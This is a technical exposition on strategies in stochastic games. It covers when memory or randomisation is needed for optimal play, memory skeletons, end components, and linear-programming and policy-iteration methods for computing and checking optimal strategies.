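Bouyer and colleagues give an example for the largest colour. The player chooses between $a$ and $b$. With probability $1/2$, action $a$ leads to 0s for ever; otherwise it produces a 1 and the player chooses again. Action $b$ produces a 1, then a 2 with probability $1/2$, and then 0s for ever. A player who always chooses $a$ wins only if the first attempt succeeds, because 0s after a 1 don't change the largest colour. Always choosing $b$ also wins with probability $1/2$. Choosing $a$ first and $b$ if it fails wins with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac34$.

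A similar arena works for the discounted sum. Let the discount factor be $1/2$, and let the play begin with a reward of $-1$. At every later step, the player chooses between a reward of 0 and a fair gamble on $+2$ or $-2$. Always taking 0 leaves the sum at $-1$. If the player always gambles, the discounted sum of the later rewards, measured from the first gamble, is uniformly distributed between $-4$ and 4. The player wins if this sum is at least 2, which happens with probability $1/4$. A player who gambles once and then always takes 0 wins with probability $1/2$.

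Which condition fails also suggests what the player should remember. If monotony fails, some information from before the first visit to a state matters at that state. The player must track what has happened since an earlier visit if selectivity fails. Both conditions have versions relative to a given memory skeleton, and these compare only prefixes that leave the skeleton in the same state.

### When the test is easy and when it is hard

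Every prefix-independent payoff is monotone. Putting $w$ in front of a lottery does not change its expected payoff, so the comparison between two continuations is the same after every $w$. Only selectivity needs checking. The discounted sum is not prefix-independent, but it is also monotone because past rewards never affect which continuation is best.

Randour describes selectivity informally as a guarantee that interleaving two plays never gives a play strictly better than both. Taken literally, this describes submixing, a stronger condition. The lower average satisfies selectivity but not submixing. The sequences that violate submixing contain ever longer blocks of 1s. In a finite arena, a player who can produce such blocks can also reach a cycle of only 1s, and staying on it gives an average of 1. Selectivity compares the best the player can do in each arena, so these two sequences do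 not violate it.

The test is exact but hard to apply, because both conditions quantify over all pairs of finite arenas. Checking finitely many pairs can refute a condition but cannot confirm it. Selectivity is in effect the original question restricted to arenas in which only one state causes difficulty. The theorem lets us treat states one at a time, but we still need an argument about infinite plays at each state. When Bouyer and colleagues prove selectivity for a concrete goal with chance, they separate the plays that return to $t$ infinitely often from those that eventually stay in one of the two arenas, much as Gimbert does in the submixing proof. They leave open whether an algorithm could decide the two conditions for reasonable classes of goals.

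In practice, submixing is still the better first test for a prefix-independent payoff. The exact test is most useful when submixing fails and no counterexample turns up, as when the goal is for a counter to tend to $+\infty$. Even then, one has to find a proof of selectivity.

### Adding an opponent

In a two-player arena, some states belong to the player and the others to an opponent with the opposite preference. A strategy is now optimal if it belongs to a pair in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy. Gimbert and Zielonka reduce the question of whether pure memoryless strategies are enough in these arenas to the one-player case. Suppose the player has an optimal pure memoryless strategy in every arena where the player makes all the decisions, and the opponent has one in every arena where the opponent makes all of them. Then both have optimal pure memoryless strategies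 in every finite two-player arena, with or without chance. Randour calls the version without chance the "one-to-two-player lift".

The proof again removes choices one at a time. Let $t$ be a state where the player has several actions. By induction, if only action $a$ is available at $t$, the two sides have optimal pure memoryless strategies $\sigma_a$ and $\tau_a$. Suppose the opponent follows $\tau_a$ whenever $a$ was the player's last action at $t$. Fixing this strategy leaves a one-player arena made of copies of the original, one for each action, glued at $t$. By assumption, some pure memoryless strategy is optimal there, and it always takes the same action $a^*$ at $t$. The play then stays in one copy, where the player cannot do better than $\sigma_{a^*}$ does against $\tau_{a^*}$. So $\sigma_{a^*}$ is optimal in the whole arena. The opponent's strategy still depends on the player's last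 action at $t$, but the same argument with the roles exchanged gives the opponent an optimal pure memoryless strategy.

To combine this result with the exact test, we check both the preference and its inverse. Mixing is useless for one exactly when it is useless for the other, but we must check monotony and selectivity separately for each. A parity condition and its inverse both pass the test, so neither player needs memory in a stochastic parity game. For the goal of seeing both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often, only the inverse passes, which is the preference of the opponent who wants to prevent it.

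The assumption about the opponent is necessary. The earlier payoff that is 0 if the colours end like $ab^2ab^4ab^6\ldots$ and 1 otherwise shows why. A player alone never needs memory for it, but a player facing an opponent may. This does not contradict the lift, because an opponent alone needs unbounded memory to produce such a sequence. Bouyer and colleagues leave open whether there is an exact test for arenas with chance and an opponent when only one side must play without memory.

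### The lift fails for randomised strategies

The proof of the lift depends on a pure choice at $t$. If the player randomises there, the play can keep moving from copy to copy, and we can no longer reduce it to a single pair $\sigma_a,\tau_a$.

Bouyer and colleagues show that the result itself also fails. In their example, every reward is $+1$ or $-1$, transitions are deterministic, and the player wants the lower long-run average to be exactly 0. A player alone can achieve this without memory whenever it is possible, by randomising between gains and losses in the right proportion. An opponent alone can play optimally with a pure memoryless strategy, by reaching a cycle with a non-zero average and staying on it. When the two take turns choosing $+1$ or $-1$, the player can win by always answering with the opposite of the opponent's last choice, which takes one bit of memory. A memoryless player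 cannot win, because they choose one of the two rewards with probability at least $1/2$, and an opponent who always chooses that reward keeps the average away from 0.

Other goals need more than one bit of memory. Dantam and Mayr (June 2026) return to the combination of a positive average and a parity condition, here with the highest recurring priority required to be even. A player who randomises needs no memory for this goal in a one-player arena. In one of their two-player arenas, the opponent repeatedly picks an even number $x$ between 2 and $2n$, and the player loses $x-1$. The player then picks an odd number $y$ and gains $y+1$. Both $x$ and $y$ also count as priorities. Choosing $y=x-1$ gives a net gain of 1 per round and keeps the highest recurring priority even. A smaller $y$ gives a net loss, and a larger one, if it recurs, can make the highest recurring priority odd. The player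 therefore has to remember $x$, and Dantam and Mayr prove that with fewer than $n$ memory states, even a randomising player cannot guarantee any positive probability of winning.

Their strongest counterexample requires infinite memory. Some states are marked, and the player wins if the play eventually stays in marked states forever, or if it visits them infinitely often and the running total of rewards does not tend to $-\infty$. This goal is prefix-independent. In all one-player stochastic arenas, both sides have optimal memoryless strategies, provided they may randomise.

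The two-player arena has two states and no randomness. The opponent controls the marked state, where each step subtracts 1 from the player's total, and the player controls the other, where each step adds 1. In each state, whoever controls it chooses whether to stay or switch. A player with unlimited memory can always win by staying in the unmarked state, whenever the opponent switches to it, until the total is back at 0 and then returning to the marked state. If the opponent never switches again, the play remains in the marked state and the player still wins.

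A player with a finite-memory strategy, randomised or not, cannot count how much there is to recover. If the player eventually stays in the unmarked state for ever, the player loses. Otherwise, because the memory is finite, there is a bound $K$ on the expected length of the player's stays there in the long run. An opponent who knows the strategy can leave the marked state with probability $1/(2K)$ at each step, and so stays there for $2K$ steps on average. The play then spends at least two thirds of its time in the marked state, so the average reward is at most $-1/3$, the total tends to $-\infty$, and the player wins with probability 0.

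This example needs an unbounded counter where the 2023 example needed only a single bit, but it makes a weaker assumption about the opponent. In the 2023 example, the opponent had pure memoryless optimal strategies in one-player arenas. Here, the opponent may have to randomise to play optimally without memory in those arenas.

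## How much memory is needed, and whether randomness can replace it

When no pure memoryless strategy is optimal, the player often lacks only a little information about the past. In the arena where the largest colour must be even, the player had to know whether the first colour was 0 or 1. If chance had led to different choice states after 0 and 1, a pure memoryless strategy would have won with probability $3/4$. Memory supplies information that the state leaves out, so we can instead add that information to the state.

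### Adding memory to the arena

A memory skeleton consists of a set $M$ of memory states, an initial state $m_0$ and an update function $\alpha$. When the skeleton reads colour $c$ in memory state $m$, it moves to $\alpha(m,c)$. The product of an arena with the skeleton has the pairs $(s,m)$ as states. Each pair offers the same actions as $s$, with the same colours, and the transition probabilities are

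$$\delta'\big((s,m),a,(s',m')\big)=\begin{cases}\delta(s,a,s') & \text{if } m'=\alpha(m,\mathrm{col}(s,a)),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Play starts in a pair $(s,m_0)$.

A strategy based on the skeleton uses only $s$ and $m$ to choose an action, so it is a memoryless strategy in the product. The colours of a history determine its memory states, so the histories of the arena and the product correspond one to one, and the player can induce the same lotteries in both. Bouyer and colleagues conclude that a strategy based on the skeleton is optimal in the arena exactly when its memoryless counterpart is optimal in the product. Any test for whether pure memoryless strategies are enough can therefore be applied to the product to check whether a given skeleton is enough.

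The product has at most $|S|\cdot|M|$ states. With a two-state skeleton, the three-state arena grows to six states. The centre appears twice, so there are four pure strategies to try. If each state of an arena already determines the memory state, the product is a copy of the arena, and the player gains nothing from the skeleton.

### Remembering the largest colour

A skeleton that stores the largest colour seen so far repairs weak parity. It starts at 0 and updates by $\alpha(m,c)=\max\{m,c\}$. If every whole number can be a colour, it has infinitely many states, but it reaches only finitely many of them in a finite arena. Bouyer and colleagues allow such skeletons but exclude one that stores the sum of the colours seen so far, because reading 1 repeatedly would take it through infinitely many states.

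In the earlier arena, the choice state $t$ splits into $(t,0)$ and $(t,1)$. The player chooses the safe action $a$ in $(t,0)$ and the gamble $b$ in $(t,1)$. The same skeleton works for Horn's goal of seeing 1 at least once and never seeing 2. The player tries while the memory state is 0 and idles once it is 1.

We can prove that this memory is enough in every finite arena by turning weak parity into ordinary parity. The memory state never decreases, so it eventually stays at the play's largest colour. We give each move in the product of the arena and the memory a priority equal to the new memory state. The highest recurring priority is then the largest colour, so a play satisfies weak parity exactly when it satisfies ordinary parity in the product. Parity conditions have pure memoryless optimal strategies, so the player has one in the product.

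### A recipe for omega-regular conditions

A winning condition is omega-regular if a finite automaton can recognise it. Parity, Streett, reachability and safety conditions are all omega-regular, as are their logical combinations. Each omega-regular condition has a deterministic parity automaton, which is a finite memory skeleton with a priority attached to each update. A colour sequence satisfies the condition exactly when the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even.

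Bouyer and colleagues point out that the automaton can serve as the memory in every arena. We take the product, replace the colours with the automaton's priorities, and find a pure memoryless strategy for the resulting parity condition. For the goal of seeing both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often, two memory states are enough:

| Memory state | After $a$ | After $b$ | After $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for $a$ | Wait for $b$, priority 1 | No change, priority 1 | No change, priority 1 |
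| Waiting for $b$ | No change, priority 1 | Wait for $a$, priority 2 | No change, priority 1 |

Priority 2 occurs infinitely often exactly when both $a$ and $b$ do. In the product with the three-state arena, the optimal strategy goes left when the next letter needed is $a$ and right when it is $b$.

The number of automaton states is only an upper bound on the memory the player needs. For example, the opposite goal, seeing at least one of the two letters only finitely often, is prefix-independent and submixing, so the player needs no memory. But a parity automaton for this goal needs two states. With a single state, each letter would have a fixed priority. Both priorities would have to be even, since $a,a,a,\ldots$ and $b,b,b,\ldots$ win, and then $a,b,a,b,\ldots$ would also win, though it should lose.

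Some goals are outside the recipe altogether. No finite automaton recognises the sequences that eventually repeat some finite block for ever.

### The exact test with a memory skeleton

If we suspect that a skeleton $\mathcal M$ is enough but have no parity automaton, we can use Bouyer and colleagues' versions of monotony and selectivity for $\mathcal M$.

- **$\mathcal M$-monotony.** For every memory state $m$ and any two arenas with starting states, one arena is at least as good as the other after all finite sequences $w$ that take the skeleton from $m_0$ to $m$.
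- **$\mathcal M$-selectivity.** Take a memory state $m$ and two arenas in which every return to the starting state takes the skeleton from $m$ back to $m$. After any $w$ that leads to $m$, gluing the arenas together at their starting states gives the player nothing better than the better of the two.

If mixing is useless, pure strategies based on $\mathcal M$ suffice in every finite one-player stochastic arena exactly when the preference has both properties. When $\mathcal M$ has a single state, this is the theorem about pure memoryless strategies.

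Weak parity meets the criterion with a memory that stores the largest colour seen so far. If $w$ and $w'$ have the same largest colour, the same continuations win after both, which gives $\mathcal M$-monotony.

For $\mathcal M$-selectivity, let $t$ be the glued state. A play that returns to $t$ infinitely often with memory state $m$ has largest colour $m$. If $m$ is even and the player can return to $t$ with probability 1, then repeating one suitable action at $t$ wins with probability 1. Otherwise, returning infinitely often either loses or has probability 0, so only plays that eventually leave $t$ for good can contribute to the probability of winning. As in the submixing proof, the player can do at least as well by staying in one of the two arenas.

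Monotony and selectivity still hold when we add more memory, because the test then compares fewer prefixes with one another. We can therefore run two skeletons in parallel, one that ensures monotony and one that ensures selectivity. A natural candidate for the first is a skeleton that puts two prefixes in different states whenever some continuation wins after only one of them. For a prefix-independent goal, this skeleton has a single state, so any memory the player needs must come from the second skeleton.

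### Four levels of memory

| What the player needs | Example |
|---|---|
| One skeleton for all arenas | The largest colour must be even |
| Finite memory that grows with the arena | Visit a target for ever without running out of energy |
| An unlimited clock | Service ever more rarely while maximising the average |
| Unlimited memory of chance events | Bet until the total reaches 100 |

**One skeleton for all arenas.** The skeleton may depend on the colours and the goal, but not on the number of states. Such a skeleton exists for every omega-regular condition and for a fixed horizon of $N$ steps, where a counter from 0 to $N$ works in every arena. Bouyer and colleagues prove that, as in the memoryless case, the player then also has a strategy based on the skeleton that remains optimal after every history. Finite memory that depends on the arena does not guarantee this.

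Some objectives need finite memory that grows with the arena. Suppose a state $s$ has a loop that adds 1 unit of energy, and a detour that uses 1 unit in each of $n$ moves before it passes a target and returns to $s$. The energy starts at 0 and must never fall below 0, and the player must visit the target infinitely often. The player must therefore take the loop at least $n$ times before the first detour. If a pure strategy had the same memory state at two of the first $n+1$ visits to $s$, it would keep taking the loop for ever, so it needs at least $n+1$ memory states. That many are enough, because the player can count $n$ loops before each detour. The arenas use the same three colours for every $n$, but no single finite skeleton works for all of them.

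This goal is an energy parity condition. Finite memory is enough for such conditions in arenas without chance, but Bouyer and colleagues note that one-player arenas with chance can require infinite memory.

A player who services at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … needs only an unlimited clock, which tracks the step number. If the arena has no chance, a clock is always enough from a given starting state, because a pure strategy produces a single play, so the step number determines the next action.

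**Unlimited memory of chance events.** In a stochastic arena, the step number may not contain the relevant information. The player who bets on fair coins until the total reaches 100 has to know the total. A pure strategy that uses only the step number must fix the quitting time in advance, so it earns 0 on average.

### When dice can replace memory

A fair coin can replace the bit of memory needed to make two colours appear infinitely often, as in the three-state arena. In one-player arenas, random choices can replace memory in this way for every Muller condition. A Muller condition lists sets of colours, and the player wins if the set of colours that appear infinitely often is on the list.

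The proof uses end components, which are sets of states and actions within which the player can stay forever and travel between any two states. With probability 1, the moves that occur infinitely often in a play form an end component. An end component is winning if its set of colours is on the list. Inside a winning component, a player who chooses uniformly at random among the component's actions makes every move in it infinitely often with probability 1, and so wins with probability 1.

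If two end components overlap, their union is also an end component, and the player can reach any state in it with probability 1. The player therefore needs only one winning component in each maximal end component that contains one, and can move to it from the other states there. Outside these maximal end components, the player maximises the probability of reaching one of them, which requires neither randomness nor memory. The resulting strategy is memoryless, and it is optimal because no strategy can win without ending up in a winning component.

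*Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* (2012) also studies whether randomness can replace memory, in this case for quantitative goals. In one-player arenas, a randomised memoryless strategy can replace a pure finite-memory one for goals about several long-run averages, with or without a parity condition, but not for energy goals.

### When they cannot

A memoryless player who randomizes must use the same probabilities at every visit to a state, whatever has happened before. This can make something happen again and again but cannot ensure that it happens exactly once, so randomness did not help in Horn's arena. It also did not help in the weak parity arena, where the player should gamble only after a 1. In the entropy example of Akshay and colleagues, the player should act differently at odd and even times, which fixed probabilities also do not allow.

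Energy goals are a borderline case. Take the earlier arena with $n=1$, so that the loop adds one unit and the detour uses one. Alternating between them always wins. A memoryless player who takes the detour with probability $p$ loses immediately with probability $p$, by choosing it on the first visit. For $0<p<1/2$, the energy rises in the long run, and the standard formula for random walks gives a winning probability of

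$$1-\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{1-2p}{1-p}.$$

At $p=0.01$ this is about 0.99. Smaller positive values of $p$ bring it as close to 1 as we like, but at $p=0$ the player never visits the target. So randomization can approximate what one bit of memory achieves, but cannot match it.

### What an opponent changes

As we saw, a player facing an opponent can need memory even where randomisation would replace it for a single player. *Random Fruits on the Zielonka Tree* (Horn, 2009) gives matching upper and lower bounds on the memory that a randomising player needs for Muller conditions in stochastic games. Horn recalls that such a player needs no memory if the condition is upward-closed, meaning that adding recurring colours never turns a win into a loss.

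Dantam and Mayr prove that when the objective combines a positive average with parity, a randomising player who can win with probability 1 needs at most one memory state per even priority. For pure strategies, the best upper bound they give on memory is doubly exponential in the size of the game. Their randomised strategy also changes its memory state at random, with a small probability at each step, so a phase of play lasts a long time on average without the player having to count steps.

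Randomness saves much less memory when several averages must all be positive. In another game by Dantam and Mayr, the opponent makes $k$ binary choices in each round, and the player then makes $k$ binary choices. Each choice by the opponent adds 1 to one running total and subtracts 1 from another. The player cancels both changes by copying the choice. Each round also adds $2^{-2k}$ to all $2k$ totals, so a player who copies every choice wins.

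Suppose the player has only $m<2^k$ memory states, and let $q_j$ be the long-run probability of copying correctly when the opponent always uses pattern $j$. In each memory state, the probabilities of the $2^k$ possible replies add up to 1. Hence

$$\sum_j q_j\le m\le 2^k-1,$$

and for some pattern the player makes a mistake with probability at least $2^{-k}$. There are fewer than $2^k$ wrong replies, so one of them has probability at least $2^{-2k}$. It costs some total 2 units each time, which outweighs the bonus. The player therefore needs $2^k$ memory states to win with probability 1, even with dice.

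### Goals that need both

Memory cannot always replace randomness. A player who must choose permanently between loops with rewards $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ needs a coin toss to make both expected averages at least 1, just as a player with a single choice needed one to see a colour with probability exactly one half. *Strategy Synthesis for Multi-dimensional Quantitative Objectives* uses a similar example to show that randomness can replace memory, but not the reverse.

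Now let the player return to the choice after every step, with one loop coloured $a$ and the other $b$. The player wants to see only $a$ with probability at least $1/2$ and only $b$ with probability at least $1/2$. A pure strategy produces a single play, so it cannot meet both requirements. A memoryless player who tosses a coin at each visit sees both colours with probability 1, and so meets neither. The player has to toss a fair coin once, remember the result, and take the same loop forever.

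As the commuter example showed, choosing a pure strategy at random at the start is often sufficient when there are several payoffs. That result required finite expectations. Main and Randour show that if expectations are always well defined but some can be infinite, mixing finitely many pure strategies still approximates every achievable list of expected payoffs.

They also prove that the player doesn't need randomness when the payoffs have a strict order of priority, meaning that a later payoff matters only if all earlier ones are equal. In this case, if all expectations are finite, then for every strategy some pure strategy does at least as well. Randomness helps only when the player has to balance the payoffs against one another.

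If the player randomizes only once, at the start, the chosen strategy can still need memory. For the goal of seeing both $a$ and $b$ infinitely often, a random choice between "always $a$" and "always $b$" wins with probability 0. To exactly reproduce a coin toss at every visit, the player would have to choose among uncountably many pure strategies at the start, and infinitely many of them would need infinite memory.

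### What counts as a unit of memory

Researchers usually measure memory by the number of memory states, but the number needed depends on where the strategy may randomize. Randour distinguishes three places: the initial memory state, the choice of action and the memory update. By Kuhn's theorem, randomizing at every step is equivalent to choosing a pure strategy at random at the start if memory is unlimited, but this equivalence fails with finite memory.

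For example, suppose the goal is to see only $a$ with probability $1/2$ and only $b$ with probability $1/2$. If the initial memory state can be random, two memory states are enough, one for each loop. If only the choice of action can be random, the player needs three: one for making the random choice, and one for each result.

The number of memory states needed also depends on what the memory can read. The skeletons above are what Randour calls chromatic memory, because they read only colours. Chaotic memory can read the actual moves. In one arena, a random move at the start determines whether 12 or 24 ones precede a choice. Two states of chaotic memory are enough there for the player who wants a non-negative discounted sum, because the player can record the outcome of that move.

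A colour-reading skeleton needs five states. After 12 ones, a skeleton with at most four states has entered a cycle of length 1, 2, 3 or 4. All these lengths divide 12, so another 12 ones bring it back to the same state. With five states, it can count the ones modulo 5, which gives 2 after 12 ones and 4 after 24. Chromatic memory has the advantage that the same skeleton can work in many arenas, while chaotic memory has to fit the moves of a particular arena.

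A strategy that needs many memory states may still be simple. In a variant of the energy example, Randour considers a player who must take a loop $N$ times before each visit to a target. An ordinary automaton needs $N+1$ states for this, but an engineer could implement it with a single counter. Some recent work therefore adds counters to the automata, which makes such strategies shorter to write down and easier to explain. Randour also mentions strategy machines modelled on Turing machines, which make it possible to study how quickly a strategy reaches a decision. He argues that the field still lacks a theory of complexity that does not depend on how a strategy is written down.

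## Finding the strategy and checking that it is optimal

If some pure memoryless strategy is optimal, we can find an optimal one by evaluating all $\prod_s|A(s)|$ pure memoryless strategies, but much faster methods exist for most standard payoffs. The same methods find finite-memory strategies when applied to the product of the arena with a memory skeleton.

### Discounted reward as a linear program

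We return to the stay/go arena, with discount factor 0.9. In $s$, staying gives a reward of 1, while going gives 0 and leads to $u$ or back to $s$ with probability $1/2$ each. State $u$ gives a reward of 3 at every step.

The maximum in the optimality equation is not linear, but we can replace it with one linear inequality per action:

$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_z w(z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w(z)\ \ge\ r(z,a)+d\sum_{z'}\delta(z,a,z')\,w(z')\ \text{ for all } z,a.$$

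Any vector $w$ that satisfies these inequalities also satisfies $w\ge\Psi w$. Applying $\Psi$ repeatedly to $w$ therefore never raises any entry, and the result converges to the value, so $w$ is at least the value in every state. The value itself satisfies the inequalities, so it is the only minimiser.

In the example, the inequality for $u$ gives $w(u)\ge30$. Staying gives $w(s)\ge10$, and going gives $w(s)\ge0.45\,w(s)+0.45\,w(u)$, which simplifies to $w(s)\ge\tfrac9{11}w(u)$. The minimum is at $w(u)=30$ and $w(s)\approx24.5$. The inequality for going holds with equality there, so going is optimal.

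The dual program has a variable $x(z,a)$ for the expected discounted number of times the player takes $a$ in $z$, added up over one play from each starting state:

$$\text{maximise}\ \sum_{z,a}r(z,a)\,x(z,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a x(z',a)=1+d\sum_{z,a}\delta(z,a,z')\,x(z,a)\ \text{ for all } z',\qquad x\ge0.$$

There are $|S|$ equations, so a vertex of the feasible region has at most $|S|$ positive variables. Each state has at least one positive variable, because a play starts there. A vertex therefore gives exactly one action per state, which is a pure memoryless strategy.

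### Policy iteration

Policy iteration starts with any pure memoryless strategy and computes its payoff $w$ from each state. It then finds actions that would improve the payoff if the player took them once and then returned to the current strategy. Howard's version switches to the best such action in every state at once, while the simplex method moves from vertex to vertex and so changes the action in one state at a time.

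| Round | Strategy in $s$ | $w(s)$ | Stay once, then follow the strategy | Go once, then follow the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay | 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 2 | Go | 24.5 | 23.1 | 24.5 |

In round 1, going once is worth $0.45\cdot10+0.45\cdot30=18$, so the player switches. In round 2, no action is better than the current one, so the method stops.

Switching actions never lowers the payoff in any state. Let $\Psi'$ be the map $\Psi$ with the new strategy's actions in place of the maximum. The new actions were chosen so that $\Psi'w\ge w$, and applying $\Psi'$ repeatedly raises $w$ to the new strategy's payoff. Since the payoff improves in at least one state each round, no strategy repeats, and there are finitely many strategies, so the process stops. When no switch is left, $w$ solves the optimality equation and the strategy is optimal.

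### End components

Long-run payoffs depend on where the play ends up. With probability 1, this is an end component, a set of states and actions within which the player can stay for ever and travel between any two states.

The algorithm for finding the maximal end components splits the arena into groups of states that can all reach one another. It deletes every action that might leave its group, then every state left with no actions. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. Every round but the last deletes an action or a state, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

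Suppose a player who maximises the average reward starts in state $x$, which has two actions. One is a loop with reward 4, and the other is a gamble that leads to $y_1$ or $z$ with equal probability. State $z$ has only a loop with reward 0. In $y_1$ the player can take a loop with reward 6 or move to $y_2$ with reward 8, and the only move from $y_2$ leads back to $y_1$ with reward 12. The maximal end components are $x$ with its loop, $y_1$ and $y_2$ with all their actions, and $z$ with its loop, so the gamble belongs to none of them.

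The next step is to find the best average $g$ inside each component. All its states have the same best average, because the player can travel between them first. It is the smallest $g$ for which some $h$ satisfies

$$g+h(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\delta(s,a,s')\,h(s')$$

for all of the component's actions. For $y_1$ and $y_2$, adding the inequalities for the two moves between them gives $2g\ge8+12$. With $g=10$, $h(y_1)=0$ and $h(y_2)=2$, all three inequalities hold, so the best average is 10.

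The last step shrinks each maximal end component to a single state, where the player can either settle, for a payoff of $g$, or take any action that leaves the component. In $x$, settling is worth 4 and the gamble is worth $\tfrac12\cdot10+\tfrac12\cdot0=5$, so the player should gamble. The only end components left in the shrunken arena are those reached by settling, so the play eventually settles whatever the player does, and actions that attain the maximum in the optimality equation are optimal.

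The result gives a strategy for the original arena. A player who settles in a component follows the best strategy inside it. A player who leaves through action $a$ in state $s$ heads for $s$ from the component's other states and takes $a$ there. Both plans are pure and memoryless.

Only the middle step depends on the payoff:

| Payoff | Best value inside a maximal end component |
|---|---|
| Highest recurring reward | The highest reward of any of its moves |
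| Lowest recurring reward | The largest $\theta$ for which an end component survives after deleting all moves with rewards below $\theta$ |
| Average reward | The smallest $g$ in the linear program above |
| Parity | 1 if it contains a winning end component, otherwise 0 |

For parity, suppose the player wants the highest recurring priority to be even. For each even $p$, the algorithm deletes all moves with priority above $p$, computes the maximal end components of what remains, and keeps those that contain a move with priority $p$. Inside such a component, the player picks one of these moves and always plays to reach it, which wins with probability 1. If two components overlap, the one with the higher $p$ contains the other, so the player uses the larger one. Outside these components, the player maximises the probability of reaching one.

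Maximising efficiency, the ratio of reward to cost, takes one more step. Chen and colleagues use variables for the long-run frequency of each action, so efficiency is a ratio of two linear expressions. Rescaling the variables so that the total cost is 1 gives an ordinary linear program. For the cleaning robot, which can collect 3 units of rubbish for 2 units of energy or 8 for 10, the program maximises $3x_1+8x_2$ subject to $2x_1+10x_2=1$. The solution is $x_1=1/2$, with efficiency 1.5.

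### How hard the computation is

All these methods combine graph searches with linear programs of moderate size, so they take polynomial time. But until recently, the number of arithmetic operations could grow with the number of digits in the rewards, probabilities and discount factor. An algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of operations depends only on the number of states and actions.

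For a fixed discount factor, Ye had found such algorithms. According to Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, Ye showed that Howard's policy iteration and the simplex method with Dantzig's rule stop after at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{mn}{1-d}\log\frac{n}{1-d}\right)$$

rounds, where $n$ is the number of states and $m$ the total number of actions. The factor $1/(1-d)$ is 10 at $d=0.9$ and 1,000 at $d=0.999$.

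*Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) reports that Howard's method can take exponentially many rounds when the discount factor is part of the input, even without chance. The dependence on $d$ is therefore not just a weakness of the proof. The simplex method with Dantzig's rule, however, remains strongly polynomial in arenas without chance. Friedmann proved exponential lower bounds for several other rules for choosing switches by building two-player parity games on which these rules are slow and converting the games into Markov decision processes.

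Picking a discount factor close to 1 is also a risky way to solve an average-reward problem. Suppose a player chooses between a single reward of 1,000,000 and a reward of 1 at every step. The second option has the higher average, but its discounted reward is higher only when $d>0.999999$. Lu, Xiao and Fang (2026) recall in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* that the discount factor may have to be exponentially close to 1 even with one player and a single random state.

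On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation. The linear program for a single player's discounted reward has $|S|$ variables and one inequality per action, so the new algorithm solves it in a number of operations that does not depend on $d$, the rewards or the probabilities. The same holds for average reward, reachability and parity, since the graph searches depend only on which probabilities are positive.

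The result also helps a player who knows the rewards and probabilities only approximately and wants to maximize the worst-case discounted reward. For a fixed discount factor and uncertainty described by separate linear constraints for each action, Zhong and Ye had reduced this problem to a single linear program that can be built in strongly polynomial time. Their reduction and the November algorithm together solve the problem in strongly polynomial time.

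OpenAI also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts explains that this rules out a polynomial simplex method that visits only vertices. That result concerns linear programs in general. In the dual program for discounted reward, however, changing the action in one state moves the player to a neighbouring vertex, so any two strategies are at most $|S|$ steps apart. A short path to the optimum therefore always exists, but the difficulty is finding it. The new algorithm does not settle whether some simple switching rule always finds one.

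With an opponent, the optimality equation contains both maxima and minima, and the linear program above no longer works. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results as of 7 October, includes algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games that run in quasipolynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, late November 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic games in which both players see the state. Lu and colleagues give a strongly polynomial algorithm for average reward when the number $k$ of random states is fixed. It takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations in an arena of size $N$.

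For an arbitrary payoff that passes the submixing test or the exact test, the existence proofs give only an exponential method. The induction for submixing payoffs, if run in full, evaluates every pure memoryless strategy.

### Checking a proposed strategy

To check whether a strategy $\sigma$ is optimal for discounted reward, we solve the linear equations for its payoff $w$ and check whether $w$ satisfies all the inequalities of the first linear program. If it does, $\sigma$ is optimal. If an inequality fails, switching to the action in that inequality improves on $\sigma$.

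For average reward, let $P$ be the transition matrix of $\sigma$ and $r$ its vector of rewards. Lu and colleagues compute the averages $g$ from the linear system

$$(I-P)\,g=0,\qquad g+(I-P)\,h=r.$$

It determines $g$ uniquely, but not $h$. The strategy is optimal if no action leads to a higher expected $g$ and every action that keeps the expected $g$ unchanged satisfies the inequality above for $g$ and $h$.

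A strategy that fails this check may still be optimal, however. In the stay/go arena, "dawdle" reaches $u$ with probability $1/4$, while "go" reaches it with probability $1/2$. Always dawdling has the optimal average of 3, with $h(u)=0$ and $h(s)=-12$. But "go" violates the inequality, because $0+\tfrac12\cdot(-12)=-6$ is more than $3-12=-9$. Switching to "go" would get the player to $u$ sooner, which does not change the average.

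The standard mistake is to compute the value first and then accept any strategy whose actions attain the maximum in the optimality equation. As we saw, this is correct for discounted reward but not for reachability. Suppose a state $s$ offers a loop back to $s$ and a gamble that reaches the goal with probability $1/2$ and otherwise ends in a dead end. The optimality equation is

$$v(s)=\max\{v(s),\tfrac12\}.$$

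The value is $1/2$, and at $v(s)=1/2$ both actions attain the maximum. But a player who always takes the loop never reaches the goal.

Every number from $1/2$ upwards satisfies the equation, so an iteration that starts from $v(s)=1$ stays at 1. Starting from 0 gives the right limit, but it is hard to know when to stop. If each attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.001 and otherwise returns to the same state, the value is 1, but the first two iterates are 0.001 and 0.001999. A program that stops as soon as the change falls below 0.001 would report about 0.002. With discounting, if the last change is $c$, the error is at most $cd/(1-d)$.

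To check a strategy for reachability, we have to use its own payoff instead of the value. For the loop, the linear equation is $w(s)=w(s)$, which every number satisfies, so we first set $w$ to 0 wherever the strategy has no path to the goal. Then $w(s)=0$, but the gamble gives $1/2$, so the loop fails the check. A strategy is optimal if its payoff satisfies the inequalities for all actions.

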